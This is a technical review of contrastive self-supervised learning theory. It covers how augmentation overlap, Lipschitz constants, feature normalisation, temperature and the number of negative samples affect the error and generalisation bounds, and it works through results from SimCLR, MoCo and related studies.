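Sigma, delta and the overlap eigenvalue λ describe photographs and their views, so researchers can try to measure them without using a trained encoder. The overlap bounds require different photographs to share some views exactly. The Lipschitz bound requires only that their views be close, and Saunshi and colleagues argue that contrastive learning can work with hardly any shared views.

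### Removing transformations one at a time

Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders with five transformations, then removed them one by one until only random cropping remained. Adding a transformation can only bring the closest views of two photographs nearer together, so for a fixed delta, sigma is highest with all five. They measured accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the training images with the most similar features.

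| Transformations | SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | MoCo, CIFAR-10 | SimCLR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 89.76% | 90.12% | 57.74% |
| Without flips | 88.48% | 89.69% | 55.43% |
| Also without colour distortion | 83.50% | 86.78% | 45.10% |
| Also without conversion to greyscale | 63.23% | 75.12% | 28.01% |
| Also without blur (crops only) | 62.74% | 74.94% | 27.95% |

Accuracy fell at every step, and the same happened with Barlow Twins and with SimSiam, another method without negative samples. In a second series, which used only cropping and colour distortion, SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.8% with the distortion at full strength, 78.8% at a half, 76.4% at a quarter and 74.2% at an eighth.

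These results agree with the idea that closer views help, but colour offers another explanation. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder trained on crops alone can align them by average colour without recognising any object. Colour distortion makes this shortcut unreliable, and even at an eighth of full strength it gave accuracy 11 points higher than cropping alone. The experiments changed both this shortcut, which involves two views of the same photograph, and sigma and delta, which concern different photographs, so either could explain the gain.

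The theorem does not clearly predict the trend either. Its error bound is (1 − sigma) + R_epsilon. Adding transformations reduces the first term but can increase the second, because the encoder then has to align more views of each photograph.

### Computing sigma for ten pairs

Huang and colleagues computed sigma in a third experiment, since neither series gives a value for it. They combined the five transformations into ten pairs and trained SimCLR with each pair for 200 epochs. Within each class, they linked two photographs if their closest views were within delta of each other, then looked for the largest group in which every photograph was linked to every other. Sigma is the smallest share of a class, across all classes, that this largest group makes up.

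Finding the largest group exactly is too slow, so the paper uses an approximation that may miss part of the group. If the largest group's true share is 90%, the approximation is guaranteed to find a group with a share of at least 80%. If the true share is half or less, it guarantees nothing.

Of the ten pairs, cropping with colour distortion had the lowest 1 − sigma and the lowest error rate. Among the other pairs that included cropping, both measures were lowest with greyscale, and higher and roughly level with flips and blur. The pattern held for two values of delta, and results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

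This is more direct evidence, but the calculation compares only photographs of the same class. Suppose a transformation could turn any photograph almost black. All views of dogs would have near neighbours among the views of other dogs, and sigma would be 1, but the dark views of cats would be just as close. An encoder could separate the classes on those views only with a large Lipschitz constant L, which would make L·delta large again. Ruling this out would require computing the same distances between classes and checking that they shrink less than the distances within classes.

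### Recognising the source of a view

The identification test of Saunshi and colleagues is evidence about exact overlap. A ResNet-18 had to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from the same class a view came from. Its accuracy on new views of those images, averaged over the ten classes, was more than 99.5%, both with the full set of augmentations and without crops or flips. The crops were fairly mild, since each kept at least 30% of the image's area.

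Images can share views even when the error rate is only 0.5%. If 1% of each image's views could equally well have come from one other image, the best possible classifier would guess wrong on half of those views, giving an error rate of 0.5%. That much overlap could be enough to connect a class in Zhang and colleagues' graph, where a single shared view creates an edge.

The connections would be weak, though, since an error rate this low means λ is at most about 0.01. The bound V ≤ L_align/(2λ) then allows the within-class spread V to be 50 times L_align or more. Since V never exceeds 1 for unit-length features, the bound is useful only if L_align is below 0.02.

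The network that recognised the images has the same architecture as the contrastive encoder, apart from its output layer. Summing its output probabilities over an arbitrary half of the images would give a function that splits the class at random but has nearly the same value for every view of an image. A ResNet-18 with enough outputs can therefore represent the kind of function that contrastive learning has to avoid. If contrastive training does not find such functions, much of the reason must lie in the training process rather than the architecture.

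The test covers 5,000 images per class, whereas the theory of HaoChen and colleagues covers all the photographs that could occur. Identification gets harder with more candidates, but how much harder depends on the number of directions along which the images vary. Zhang and colleagues model photographs as random points and views as those points with added noise. The noise needed to connect a class of N points in d dimensions falls roughly in proportion to (log N/N)^(1/d). (Their printed formula has N² in place of N, which would about double the reductions below.) Increasing N from 5,000 to 5 million reduces the necessary noise by 19% if d is 30, but by only 0.2% if d is 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

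### Near views and pixel distance

A network can also identify views with high accuracy when they are very close together. Suppose two crops differ by 1% of the brightness range in each of their 3,072 values. The Euclidean distance between them is only 0.55, but a network can learn to detect the difference if it is consistent. With a typical difference of 30% per value, the distance would be 16.6.

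Saunshi and colleagues wrote a code into 16 pixels of each image, so no two images shared a view. Two random codes are still less than 3 apart on this scale, and an encoder with a small enough Lipschitz constant would hardly respond to the difference. The codes degraded the transformer's results but not the ResNet's, so close views help only if the network responds weakly to the remaining differences.

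Pixel distance is a poor guide to which differences a network responds to. If an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every value changes and the distance is 55.4, the largest possible for this image size. The original is closer to a plain grey square, at 27.7. The augmented distance of Huang and colleagues avoids part of this problem because a suitable crop can undo the shift, but crops and colour changes can't undo other differences, such as a dog turning its head.

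### Measuring overlap with features

Zhang and colleagues measured similarity on CIFAR-10 with the features of a pretrained network. They made 20 random crops of each test image and linked two images if the similarity of their most similar pair of crops exceeded a threshold.

| Crop size, as a share of the image | Links | Linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 100% | most images have none | 25% |
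| 8% to 100% | 96.4% within a class | 75% |
| 1% to 3% | 87.6% between classes | 29% |

With ten equally common classes, about 90% of randomly chosen pairs come from different classes, so the links produced by the smallest crops were almost random with respect to class. The middle setting linked mostly images of the same class. However, the pretrained features may already group images by class, so a high share of links within classes could come from the network that measured the similarity rather than from the crops.

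They also developed a measure, ARC, that needs neither labels nor a pretrained network. A view counts as confused if some view of another photograph is at least as close to it as the farthest view of its own photograph. ARC is the share of views that are not confused after training, divided by the share that were not confused before. For example, if confusion falls from 90% to 40%, ARC is 0.6/0.1 = 6. If weak augmentations produce 10% confusion at the start and training removes it all, ARC is 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

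ARC followed linear accuracy closely as Zhang and colleagues varied the type and strength of augmentation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A generalised version, which can use averages or medians to reduce the effect of single odd views, had a correlation of 0.954 with accuracy on CIFAR-10. An earlier label-free measure, the accuracy of predicting how far an image had been rotated, had a correlation of 0.905. The InfoNCE loss was much less informative, mostly staying between 4.8 and 5.0 while accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.

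This makes ARC useful for choosing augmentations, but it is weak evidence for exact overlap. Confusion can arise when the views of one photograph lie far apart compared with the gap to another photograph, even if the two photographs share no view. Two identical views have the same features under every encoder, so training cannot remove confusion between them. ARC is high when training removes a lot of confusion, so a high ARC means that many of the views initially counted as overlapping were only close.

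### Crops that no longer show the dog

Strong augmentations can also change what a view shows. Chen and colleagues give the example of a dog photograph whose random crops look like a dog, a ship, fog and a blanket. In their experiments, SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.8% to 62.9% when they added Cutout, which blanks out part of the image, to the usual five transformations. With random crops alone, accuracy was 58.6%. Limiting the crops to at most half the image lowered it to 57.1%, and adding Cutout to those smaller crops lowered it to 55.0%.

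Sigma cannot explain these drops, since adding views never lowers it. Chen and colleagues attribute them to label errors, but they infer the errors from accuracy rather than counting them. Cutout may also make alignment harder or remove useful detail without changing the label. Having people label a sample of the views without seeing the original photographs would give a direct estimate of alpha, the probability of a label change.

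To allow for label changes, Huang and colleagues add to their error bound the share of photographs that have at least one possible view outside their class, however rare that view is. If crops can be small enough to miss the dog, nearly every dog photograph counts, and the bound becomes useless. A theory that uses the probability alpha is better suited to random crops, because a rare view outside the class adds little to alpha.

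### Higher accuracy with worse alignment

Evidence from graph data challenges the idea that stronger augmentation works by pulling a class together. In *Perfect Alignment May be Poisonous to Graph Contrastive Learning*, Liu, Tang and Liu (2024) studied graphs such as collections of papers linked by citations, where the task is to classify each paper. They created views by randomly deleting links and features, so a higher deletion rate means stronger augmentation.

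As the deletion rate rose, the features of an item's original and altered versions moved further apart, so alignment got worse. Accuracy still improved until the deletions became too severe. The average distance from an item to its own class centre did not shrink, but the distance to other class centres grew sharply. Liu and colleagues conclude that stronger augmentation helps mainly by separating classes.

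The deletions seemed to preserve the labels. A trained model's predictions changed more at higher deletion rates, but the change stayed small. In a test on images, accuracy and the distance between a view and its class centre both rose as colour distortion increased from 0.2 to 0.6. The team rescaled each curve to its own range, so the results show the direction of the changes but not their size.

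Their theory supports this conclusion less well than their measurements do. One theorem gives an upper bound on the distance to other class centres. This bound rises with augmentation strength, but the distance itself may not. Another theorem gives a lower bound on the mean classifier's loss. This bound falls as alignment worsens, which permits a lower loss but does not guarantee one, as the paper acknowledges.

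The measurements do not contradict the risk bounds, because a class can spread out and still become easier to classify. If the distance from an item to its own class centre grows from 0.5 to 0.6 while the distance to the nearest other centre grows from 0.7 to 1.1, the classes are better separated. However, the measurements are evidence against the idea that tighter classes alone explain why stronger augmentation helps.

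Comparing L_align across augmentations is also misleading, since stronger augmentations produce positive pairs that are harder to align. With the augmentations held fixed, Huang and colleagues found the opposite relation, in which lower L_align went with higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10, L_align was lowest for MoCo (90.3% accuracy), followed by SimSiam (89.3%) and Barlow Twins (86.9%). However, they compared only three methods, and MoCo also separated the class centres best, which may partly explain its accuracy. A fairer test would be to train encoders with different augmentations and then measure L_align for all of them on the same views.

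### What would settle the question

Repeating the identification test with far more images per class would show how much views of different images overlap exactly. If errors stay near 0.5% with millions of images, shared views are too rare to give useful bounds. If errors rise steadily, the graph of all possible photographs may be well connected even though the graph of the training images is not.

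Testing whether near views cause classes to form requires changing how close the views of different photographs are without changing the augmentations. Chen and colleagues partially tested this by adding generated images to the training data, which gives each photograph more potential neighbours but leaves its own views unchanged. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 70.9% with InfoNCE and from 71.2% to 71.5% with the spectral loss, but the extra data could have helped for other reasons.

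A cleaner experiment would keep the number of images fixed. One training set would leave out the photographs whose views link many others in their class, and another would leave out the same number at random. Distances between views should be measured with a network trained on other data without labels, so that the class labels do not influence them. If close views of different images matter, accuracy should fall further with the first training set. Running the comparison with both a ResNet and a transformer would show how much the effect depends on the network.

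## What feature normalisation and the Lipschitz assumption contribute

The bounds of Huang and colleagues, and later bounds that build on them, assume both a Lipschitz encoder and features of a fixed length. Other bounds require only one of these assumptions, or neither.

| Bound | Feature length | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Limited, to get from a training sample to the expected loss | None |
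| *On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses* | At most r, which sets the width of the interval | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Exactly 1, to limit the cost of replacing features with class centres | None |
| HaoChen and colleagues | Free, because the loss sets the scale | None |
| Huang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues | Fixed, to turn distances into dot products | Carries closeness from views to features, and gets from average to worst-pair alignment |
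| Jiao and colleagues | Fixed, or within a range | Carries closeness from views to features |

### Why something has to fix the scale

Multiplying every feature by 0.1 reduces L_align to a hundredth of its value, but a linear probe with weights ten times as large makes exactly the same predictions. A small L_align therefore guarantees nothing until the scale is fixed, which normalisation does by setting every feature's length to r. In the theorem of Huang and colleagues, L and epsilon then appear only as L·delta/r and 2·epsilon/r, so an encoder with L = 50 and r = 10 has the same guarantee as one with L = 5 and r = 1.

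Normalisation also makes similarity equivalent to distance. For vectors of any length,

−u·v = |u − v|²/2 − (|u|² + |v|²)/2.

The last part is constant when features are normalised to lie on a sphere. Without normalisation, it lowers the loss for longer features, so the loss no longer splits into an alignment term and a penalty against collapse.

A third benefit of unit-length features is that they bound the loss. *Tight PAC-Bayesian Risk Certificates for Contrastive Learning* (van Elst and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) uses the fact that InfoNCE then never exceeds 2/t + log(M + 1), which is 9.55 for temperature t = 0.5 and M = 255 negatives. This bound helps in going from the average training loss to the expected loss, because it limits how much any single photograph can contribute.

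The spectral loss fixes the scale of the features without normalisation. Multiplying all features by s changes the loss to −2a·s² + b·s⁴, where a is the average similarity of positive pairs and b is the average squared similarity of independent views. The minimum is at s² = a/b, so shrinking the features below this scale raises the loss.

Normalisation seems to matter a great deal in practice for InfoNCE-style training. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) compares three similarity measures. Cosine similarity with normalised features scored 65.98, negative Euclidean distance without normalisation 10.63, and the plain dot product 0.43. Some of the gap may come from tuning, since a temperature and learning rate that suit cosine similarity may not suit the other two.

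### When lengths only lie in a range

A neural network without a normalising last step can map inputs close to a sphere but not exactly onto it. Jiao and colleagues therefore prove a version of the nearest-centre theorem for features with lengths between R_1 and R_2. The proof uses R_1 as the lower bound on a feature's length and R_2 as the upper bound.

Letting feature lengths range from R_1 to R_2 makes the condition harder to meet even when each class is a single point and the centres are perpendicular. In that case rho, which has to stay small, is 1 − (R_1/R_2)² instead of 0. Unequal lengths also increase the allowance for short centres, and the condition holds only if R_1/R_2 is above 0.882. A nearest-centre classifier makes no errors on distinct single-point classes, however much their lengths differ, so this restriction comes from the proof. It does little harm in the intended setting,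 where the range of lengths narrows as the network approximates the sphere more closely.

Normalising after the last layer avoids the penalty but can increase L. Rescaling vectors of length at least a to length 1 can stretch distances by a factor of up to 1/a. If the raw network has a Lipschitz constant of 5 and its shortest output has length 0.1, the normalised encoder may have an L as high as 50. Shrinking all the raw outputs doesn't help, because the Lipschitz constant and the shortest length shrink by the same factor.

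### What the discarded length does during training

*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) studies the length of the network's output before normalisation. This length affects the gradient of the loss even though it does not change the loss itself. If φ is the angle between the two outputs z and z' of a positive pair, the gradient of their cosine similarity with respect to z has length sin φ/|z| and is perpendicular to z. A step in that direction makes z longer, so each update slows the next. If the lengths of both outputs double, the maximum increase in cosine similarity from one step falls to a quarter of its previous value.

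In a real network all outputs share the same weights, so they don't always get longer, and weight decay shortens them. Draganov and colleagues also divided the initial weights by a constant so that outputs started short. After 500 epochs, this raised SimCLR's nearest-neighbour accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.2% to 87.0%, and SimSiam's on ImageNet-100 from 62.0% to 67.2%. On a set of flower photographs with classes of very unequal size, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 42.6% to 61.6%.

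L_align and L_reg depend only on directions, so the bounds cannot reflect any of this through those terms. Length affects which encoder training reaches, a part of the problem that Saunshi and colleagues criticise the bounds for omitting. Draganov and colleagues found that images unlike the training data had shorter outputs, and that accuracy was higher for images with longer outputs. By the argument about 1/a, normalisation can therefore magnify small input changes most on unfamiliar images.

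### How temperature brings the scale back

The loss depends only on r²/t, so features of length 1 at temperature 0.1 give the same loss as features of length 3.16 at temperature 1. The nearest-centre theorem contains no temperature because rescaling all features changes neither the closest centre nor L/r. Temperature does strongly affect bounds on cross-entropy.

Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar extend the surrogate-gap bound to real views and any temperature. With K balanced classes, the cross-entropy of the best linear probe is at most

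Con + log(K/M) + 2 log cosh(1/t) + D/t,

where D is the average distance from a feature to its class centre. The proof uses the weights mu_k/t. For ten perpendicular single-point classes and very many negatives, the bound compares with the actual loss of that classifier as follows:

| Temperature | Actual loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.87 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 3.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 18.6 |

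Guessing gives 2.30. As the temperature falls, the classifier improves and its guarantee gets worse, because the cosh term grows almost like 2/t.

The theorem also gives a second expression, which grows more slowly at low temperatures. It is the bound above multiplied by t, plus a quantity close to log K. But this expression is never below log K, which is already the loss of a probe with all weights at zero, so it gives no further information about the best probe.

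### The layer the loss never sees

A projection head is a small network that practitioners discard after contrastive training. When a model has one, a bound applies to the head's normalised output, while the probe uses the layer before the head.

The mismatch is partly harmless if the head P is linear. A score w·(P·f(x)) is also a linear score of f(x), so the probe can reproduce any linear classifier on the head's output. Normalising that output before classification divides all class scores of an input by the same length. If the classifier has no bias, this doesn't change the highest-scoring class, so a bound on its error rate also holds for the equivalent probe on f(x). The nearest-centre classifier has a bias, so its predictions can change.

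Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar consider a projection head that keeps only the first k coordinates of the encoder's output. A probe on the full output can do at least as well as one on those k coordinates, because it can give the rest zero weight. However, good alignment after the head does not imply good alignment before it. A head that reduces 512 coordinates to 128 discards at least 384 directions, and the views of a photograph can differ along these by any amount without affecting L_align.

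With a nonlinear head, even the error bound fails for a linear probe on the encoder's output. Suppose the encoder maps inputs to four points, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in one class and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the other. A head with one hidden layer can compute |f_1 + f_2| − 1 from the coordinates f_1 and f_2, which gives 1 for the first class and −1 for the second. The head's output separates the classes perfectly, but a linear probe on the encoder's output classifies at most three of the four points correctly. These bounds therefore don't explain the accuracy of real probes on the encoder's output.

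### The price of the worst pair

The Lipschitz assumption loosens the risk bound most when it is used to turn average alignment into worst-pair alignment. In Huang and colleagues' bound, R_epsilon ≤ eta(epsilon)·√L_align, the factor eta can be very large.

Take four continuous settings, such as brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, with L·C = 10 (C limits how fast the image changes with the settings), epsilon = 0.1 and only a few discrete transformations. The formula becomes

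eta = min over h of 4/( h⁸·(0.1 − 40h) ).

The minimum is at h = 0.00222, where eta is about 6·10²³. Since R_epsilon is a probability, the bound is informative only if it is below 1, which requires L_align < 2.7·10⁻⁴⁸. Such a value could not be confirmed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, because changing one coordinate of size 0.09 by the smallest possible step gives a squared distance of about 6·10⁻¹⁷. With a single continuous setting, eta is still 1.1·10⁷ and the limit on L_align is about 10⁻¹⁴.

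Much of this is avoidable. If L·C were 0.05, no two views from the continuous transformations could be more than 0.1 apart, because the settings themselves are at most 2 apart. Yet the formula still gives an eta of about 240,000. The proof waits for two random views to land in two particular small cubes of settings, and it bounds the average distance by the square root of L_align. Working with squared distances from the photograph's mean feature avoids both losses:

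1. L_align for one photograph is twice the mean squared distance of its views from their mean feature.
2. If two views are more than epsilon apart, their distances from the mean add up to more than epsilon.
3. By the Lipschitz condition, views with nearby settings must also be away from the mean. This gives a minimum contribution to L_align.

For the four settings above, the minimum is 6.4·10⁻¹⁴ per photograph, so

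R_epsilon ≤ L_align/(6.4·10⁻¹⁴).

For m equally likely transformations and no continuous ones, the same reasoning gives R_epsilon ≤ m·L_align/epsilon². With m = 10 and epsilon = 0.1, this bound is below 1 when L_align is below 0.001, whereas the earlier bound of (m²/epsilon)·√L_align is below 1 only when L_align is below 0.000001.

The bound for continuous settings improves greatly, but training still cannot achieve an alignment loss of 10⁻¹⁴. A value this small is needed because an encoder with L·C = 10 can move its features by 0.05 in one direction near one corner of the space of settings and by 0.05 in the opposite direction near another. Every photograph then has a pair of views about 0.1 apart, while L_align is only about 6·10⁻¹⁴. We can infer almost nothing about the worst pair from the average unless the encoder is much smoother than this.

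One can instead estimate R_epsilon directly by drawing many views of held-out photographs and counting the photographs that have two views more than epsilon apart. The count tends to be too low because sampling misses rare views. With 300 draws per photograph, a group of views with a total probability of 1% appears at least once in about 95% of cases. The crop that links two dogs may be rarer than that, so for the bound it would be better to search for the linking crops and measure their features.

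### Lipschitz constants of trained networks

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, note that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and they bound it from above and below. The lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm, or local stretching factor, among the sampled inputs. The upper bound is the product of the layers' largest stretching factors.

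For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the two differ by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound is already around 10²⁷ before training. Depth explains much of this growth. A residual block adds its input to the output of some layers φ, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of φ (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). If φ has a constant of 10, eight blocks in a row allow a factor of 11⁸, or about 214 million. The vision transformer that Khromov and Singh tested has no such upper bound, because attention multiplies functions of the input together.

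The true Lipschitz constant is probably near the lower bound. In a two-dimensional example, the bounds were 136 and 389, and a search over a million points found 144. Khromov and Singh blended the 1,000 ImageNet images with the highest local factors for a ResNet-18, and the factors on these blends were less than twice as high. However, this evidence doesn't prove that the constant is near the lower bound. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) computes tighter certified upper bounds, but its experiments cover only networks with random weights and networks for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits.

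Reported values also depend on the units used for pixels. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives 0.00732 as the largest ratio of output distance to input distance among pairs from 500 ImageNet images, for the early image classifier AlexNet. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 would raise this ratio to 1.87. Different photographs are also far apart in pixel values, so their ratios are weak evidence about nearly identical views. All these measurements concern classifiers trained with labels, and a contrastive encoder with normalised features may behave differently.

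If one dog's crop is close to the other's, their features are also close as long as the local factor stays moderate along the straight line between the crops, so the bound does not need a global Lipschitz constant. The feature distance is at most the length of that line times the average local factor on it. Khromov and Singh's test on blended images suggests that such lines contain no extreme values. The average local factor over the training images can be much lower than the maximum, but it cannot replace the average along the line, since a few linking crops may be unusually sensitive.

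### Does a cap on L exclude the shuffled encoders?

Saunshi and colleagues show that shuffling features between inputs can ruin an encoder's downstream performance without raising its contrastive loss. A cap on the encoder's Lipschitz constant L can rule this out, because an encoder that maps two inputs at distance s to features at distance D must have L ≥ D/s. The cap must also be high enough to allow a good encoder.

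Suppose the closest views of two photographs are 1 apart within a class and 6 apart between classes. If an encoder maps each class to a single point and the points are perpendicular, features from different classes are 1.41 apart, so its L must be at least 1.41/6, or about 0.24. If an encoder instead maps photographs of the same class to perpendicular features, its L must be at least 1.41/1, or 1.41. Capping L at 0.25 therefore allows the first encoder and rules out the second. It also keeps L·delta at or below 0.25, which is just within the nearest-centre theorem's limit of 0.268.

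In general, that limit requires views within a class to be more than five times closer together than the closest views from different classes. Since no two CIFAR-10 images can be more than 55.4 apart, perpendicular class centres require L to be at least 0.026 and delta to be below 10.5. Crops that differ by 30% of the brightness range in every value are 16.6 apart, which is too far.

A cap on L also does not rule out coarser shuffles. If a class consists of groups of photographs, with views from different groups at least 6 apart, an encoder can swap the features of whole groups and keep L at 0.24. A high sigma excludes this case because it requires every pair in the main part of the class to have close views.

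In the example with fifty coordinates, the cap on L excludes the useless encoder and allows the useful one. The useless encoder reads the signs of ten coordinates that the augmentation multiplies by a random factor between 0 and 1. When the factor is near 0, inputs with opposite signs have almost identical views but features 2 apart, so no finite L is enough. Replacing the jump in each sign with a ramp can satisfy L = 1, but this raises L_align from 0 to 0.16. The useful encoder needs only L = 0.32 and keeps L_align at 0.

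Normalisation without a cap has the opposite effect here. A linear encoder could keep just those ten irrelevant coordinates and rescale the result to length 1. All views of an input would then have the same features, because the views differ in these coordinates only by a common factor, which the rescaling removes. The guarantee that Saunshi and colleagues prove for linear encoders assumes that features are not rescaled in this way.

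It is doubtful that trained networks satisfy a strict enough cap on L. Saunshi and colleagues added 16-pixel codes to images, and two of these codes are typically about 2.8 apart. An encoder with an L of about 0.5 can give them perpendicular features, so only a lower cap would prevent this. The transformer and the Mixer apparently separated images by their codes. The ResNet did not, but its global L may still have been 0.5 or higher, since it could ignore the codes and be sensitive to other changes.

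Khromov and Singh's experiments support the same conclusion. They trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with growing shares of random labels. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rose with the share of random labels, then fell once the network could no longer fit them. Very wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones. A cap on the Lipschitz constant loose enough for a narrow network trained on the real labels might therefore allow a wide one that has memorised random labels.

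## Whether more negative samples help, and whether the bounds give useful numbers

Practitioners tend to use many negatives. SimCLR uses up to 8,192 per anchor, and CLIP, which matches images with captions, uses 32,768. But in the bounds developed from the 2019 theory, the guarantee gets worse beyond some number of negatives, because each extra one is another chance of a class collision.

### Collision against coverage

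*Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning* (Ash, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between collision and coverage. The downstream classifier has to distinguish each class from all the others, but a few negatives represent only some of them. With balanced classes, it takes 29 random draws on average to include every class when there are ten, and 7,485 when there are a thousand. A proof can account for the missing classes by adding up the losses over several sets of M negatives, and the number of sets required falls roughly as 1/M.

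Collisions work against this. The proof uses only draws without a same-class negative and divides by their probability, (1 − 1/K)^M. Apart from rounding and factors that don't involve M, the contrastive loss is then multiplied by

(1/M)·(1 − 1/K)^(−M),

which is smallest when M is about K. For ten classes, the second factor is 2.9 with 10 negatives, 194 with 50 and more than 500 billion with 256. In experiments by Ash and colleagues, results on text broadly agreed with the trade-off, but accuracy on images sometimes hardly depended on M.

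The enormous factor comes from discarding every draw that contains a collision, even though most of the negatives in such a draw belong to other classes. *Understanding Negative Samples in Instance Discriminative Self-supervised Representation Learning* (Nozawa and Sato, 2021) avoids this. Its bound gives more weight to the supervised loss over all classes as a draw becomes more likely to contain every class. For ten classes, that probability is 63% with 30 samples and 98.8% with 64. The surrogate-gap bound has no such factor either. For ten perpendicular classes at t = 1, its upper limit falls from 3.52 with one negative to 2.53 with ten and 2.34 with 256.

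Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath (2022), in *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?*, study the best encoder instead of the bound. They prove that in the 2019 model, the encoder that minimises the expected contrastive loss does not get worse downstream as M grows. For balanced classes and features of length at most 1, there is a short argument:

1. Replace every feature with its class centre. By Jensen's inequality, this cannot raise the loss, because the samples are independent once their classes are fixed.
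2. Average the loss over all ways of permuting the classes. By Jensen's inequality again, the result is at least the loss of an arrangement in which all pairs of classes are equally well separated.
3. Separate the classes as far as geometry permits, which gives the simplex.

After the first step, a negative from the anchor's class is exactly as similar to the anchor as the positive is, for any encoder. These collisions therefore raise the loss without changing which arrangement is best.

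With real views, the positive is not an independent draw from the class, so the first step of the argument fails. Consider two encoders, one that maps each of ten classes to its own vertex of a simplex and one that gives every photograph its own perpendicular direction. At temperature t = 1, the second encoder's loss is lower by 0.012 with one negative and by 0.073 with 256. At t = 0.1, the difference grows from 0.07 to 3.25. More negatives here strengthen the incentive to separate photographs of the same class. How much harm this does depends on whether overlapping views and the network's limitations prevent the encoder from scattering them.

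### How M enters the regularisation term

The negatives inside the logarithm estimate an average over all possible inputs. As M grows, Con − log M approaches a limit, and M only determines how accurate the estimate is. Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, proves that the difference shrinks like 1/M, which is faster than the 1/√M of Wang and Isola. If the loss leaves the positive out of the denominator, then

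0 ≤ limit − (Con − log M) ≤ (exp(2/t) − 1)²/(8M).

The difference cannot be negative because the logarithm is concave, so noise in the average inside it lowers the result in expectation. At t = 1 and M = 256, the right-hand side is 0.020, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow 0.17 for the same step. At t = 0.1, however, the right-hand side is about 3·10¹⁶/M. The difference can never exceed 2/t, which is 20 here, but that limit is also too loose to be useful. Whiteley gives an example in which exponential growth in 1/t is unavoidable for large M.

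The estimate is difficult when close neighbours are rare. Suppose that one input in 10,000 has the same feature as the anchor and all the others are perpendicular to it. At t = 0.1, the close inputs account for more than two thirds of the average inside the logarithm, but 97% of draws of 256 negatives contain none of them. The expected loss is then about 1.05 below its limit. With 65,536 negatives, the shortfall is 0.04. With ten perpendicular classes, one negative in ten is close, so 256 negatives are enough to reduce the shortfall to 0.02.

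Many negatives can therefore matter at low temperatures, even when far fewer would cover every class. Whether they help classification depends on the classes of the anchor's close neighbours. The loss separates easily confused classes if those neighbours belong to other classes, but it spreads out the anchor's own class if they belong to that class.

### From the training loss to the expected loss

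So far the losses have been expected values, but training minimises an average over N examples, each with an anchor, a positive and M negatives. The difference between the expected loss and the training loss is the generalisation gap. Most proofs bound it with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well some function in a family can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the training examples. A family that matches them well can fit noise, so its training loss may be much lower than its expected loss.

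In *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2023) calculate that the gap in the bound of Arora and colleagues grows like M·√(d/N), where M is the number of negative samples, d the number of feature dimensions and N the number of training examples. For the 65,536 negatives used in one well-known image experiment, the bound would need at least 65,536²·d examples to be informative, or about 550 billion when d is 128.

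Lei and colleagues reduce the dependence on M to logarithmic factors. The log-sum-exp changes by no more than the largest change in any one similarity, however many similarities there are, so it is enough to control each similarity separately. Their bound can shrink like 1/N instead of 1/√N if the training loss is close to zero. Unit-length features at t = 1 cannot reach a loss that low, because the expected loss is at least 0.313 even with one negative.

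For deep networks, the bound of Lei and colleagues multiplies the Frobenius norms of all the weight matrices. *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* (Nong, Ledent and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses spectral norms, which measure how far a matrix can stretch a vector. The 100-by-100 identity matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10, so five such layers contribute a factor of 1 instead of 100,000. The paper's basic bound contains the square of the product of spectral norms, because the loss multiplies two features that the network computes. A refined version replaces one of the two products with the largest feature length observed in the data.

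All these results compare a training loss with M negatives to an expected loss with the same M. They can show that extra negatives do little harm to the estimate, but not that they help. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, compare the training loss with the loss over all possible negatives instead, so a small M counts as an error. Whiteley also accounts for this error. The rates below leave out constants and logarithms:

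| Result | Rate | How it draws negatives | Main application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | M/√N | Separately for each anchor | Classification |
| Lei and colleagues | 1/√N | Separately for each anchor | Classification |
| Nong and colleagues | 1/√N | Separately, from other classes only | Contrastive loss of deep networks |
| Li and colleagues, supervised | 1/M + 1/√N | Separately, using relevance labels | Retrieval |
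| Li and colleagues, self-supervised | 1/√M + 1/√N | One set shared by all anchors | Retrieval |
| Whiteley | 1/M + 1/√N | Separately for each anchor | Retrieval |

The first three results assume independent training examples and bounded features. Li and colleagues assume a ReLU network with bounded spectral norms, and Whiteley assumes that small changes in the weights produce small changes in the features.

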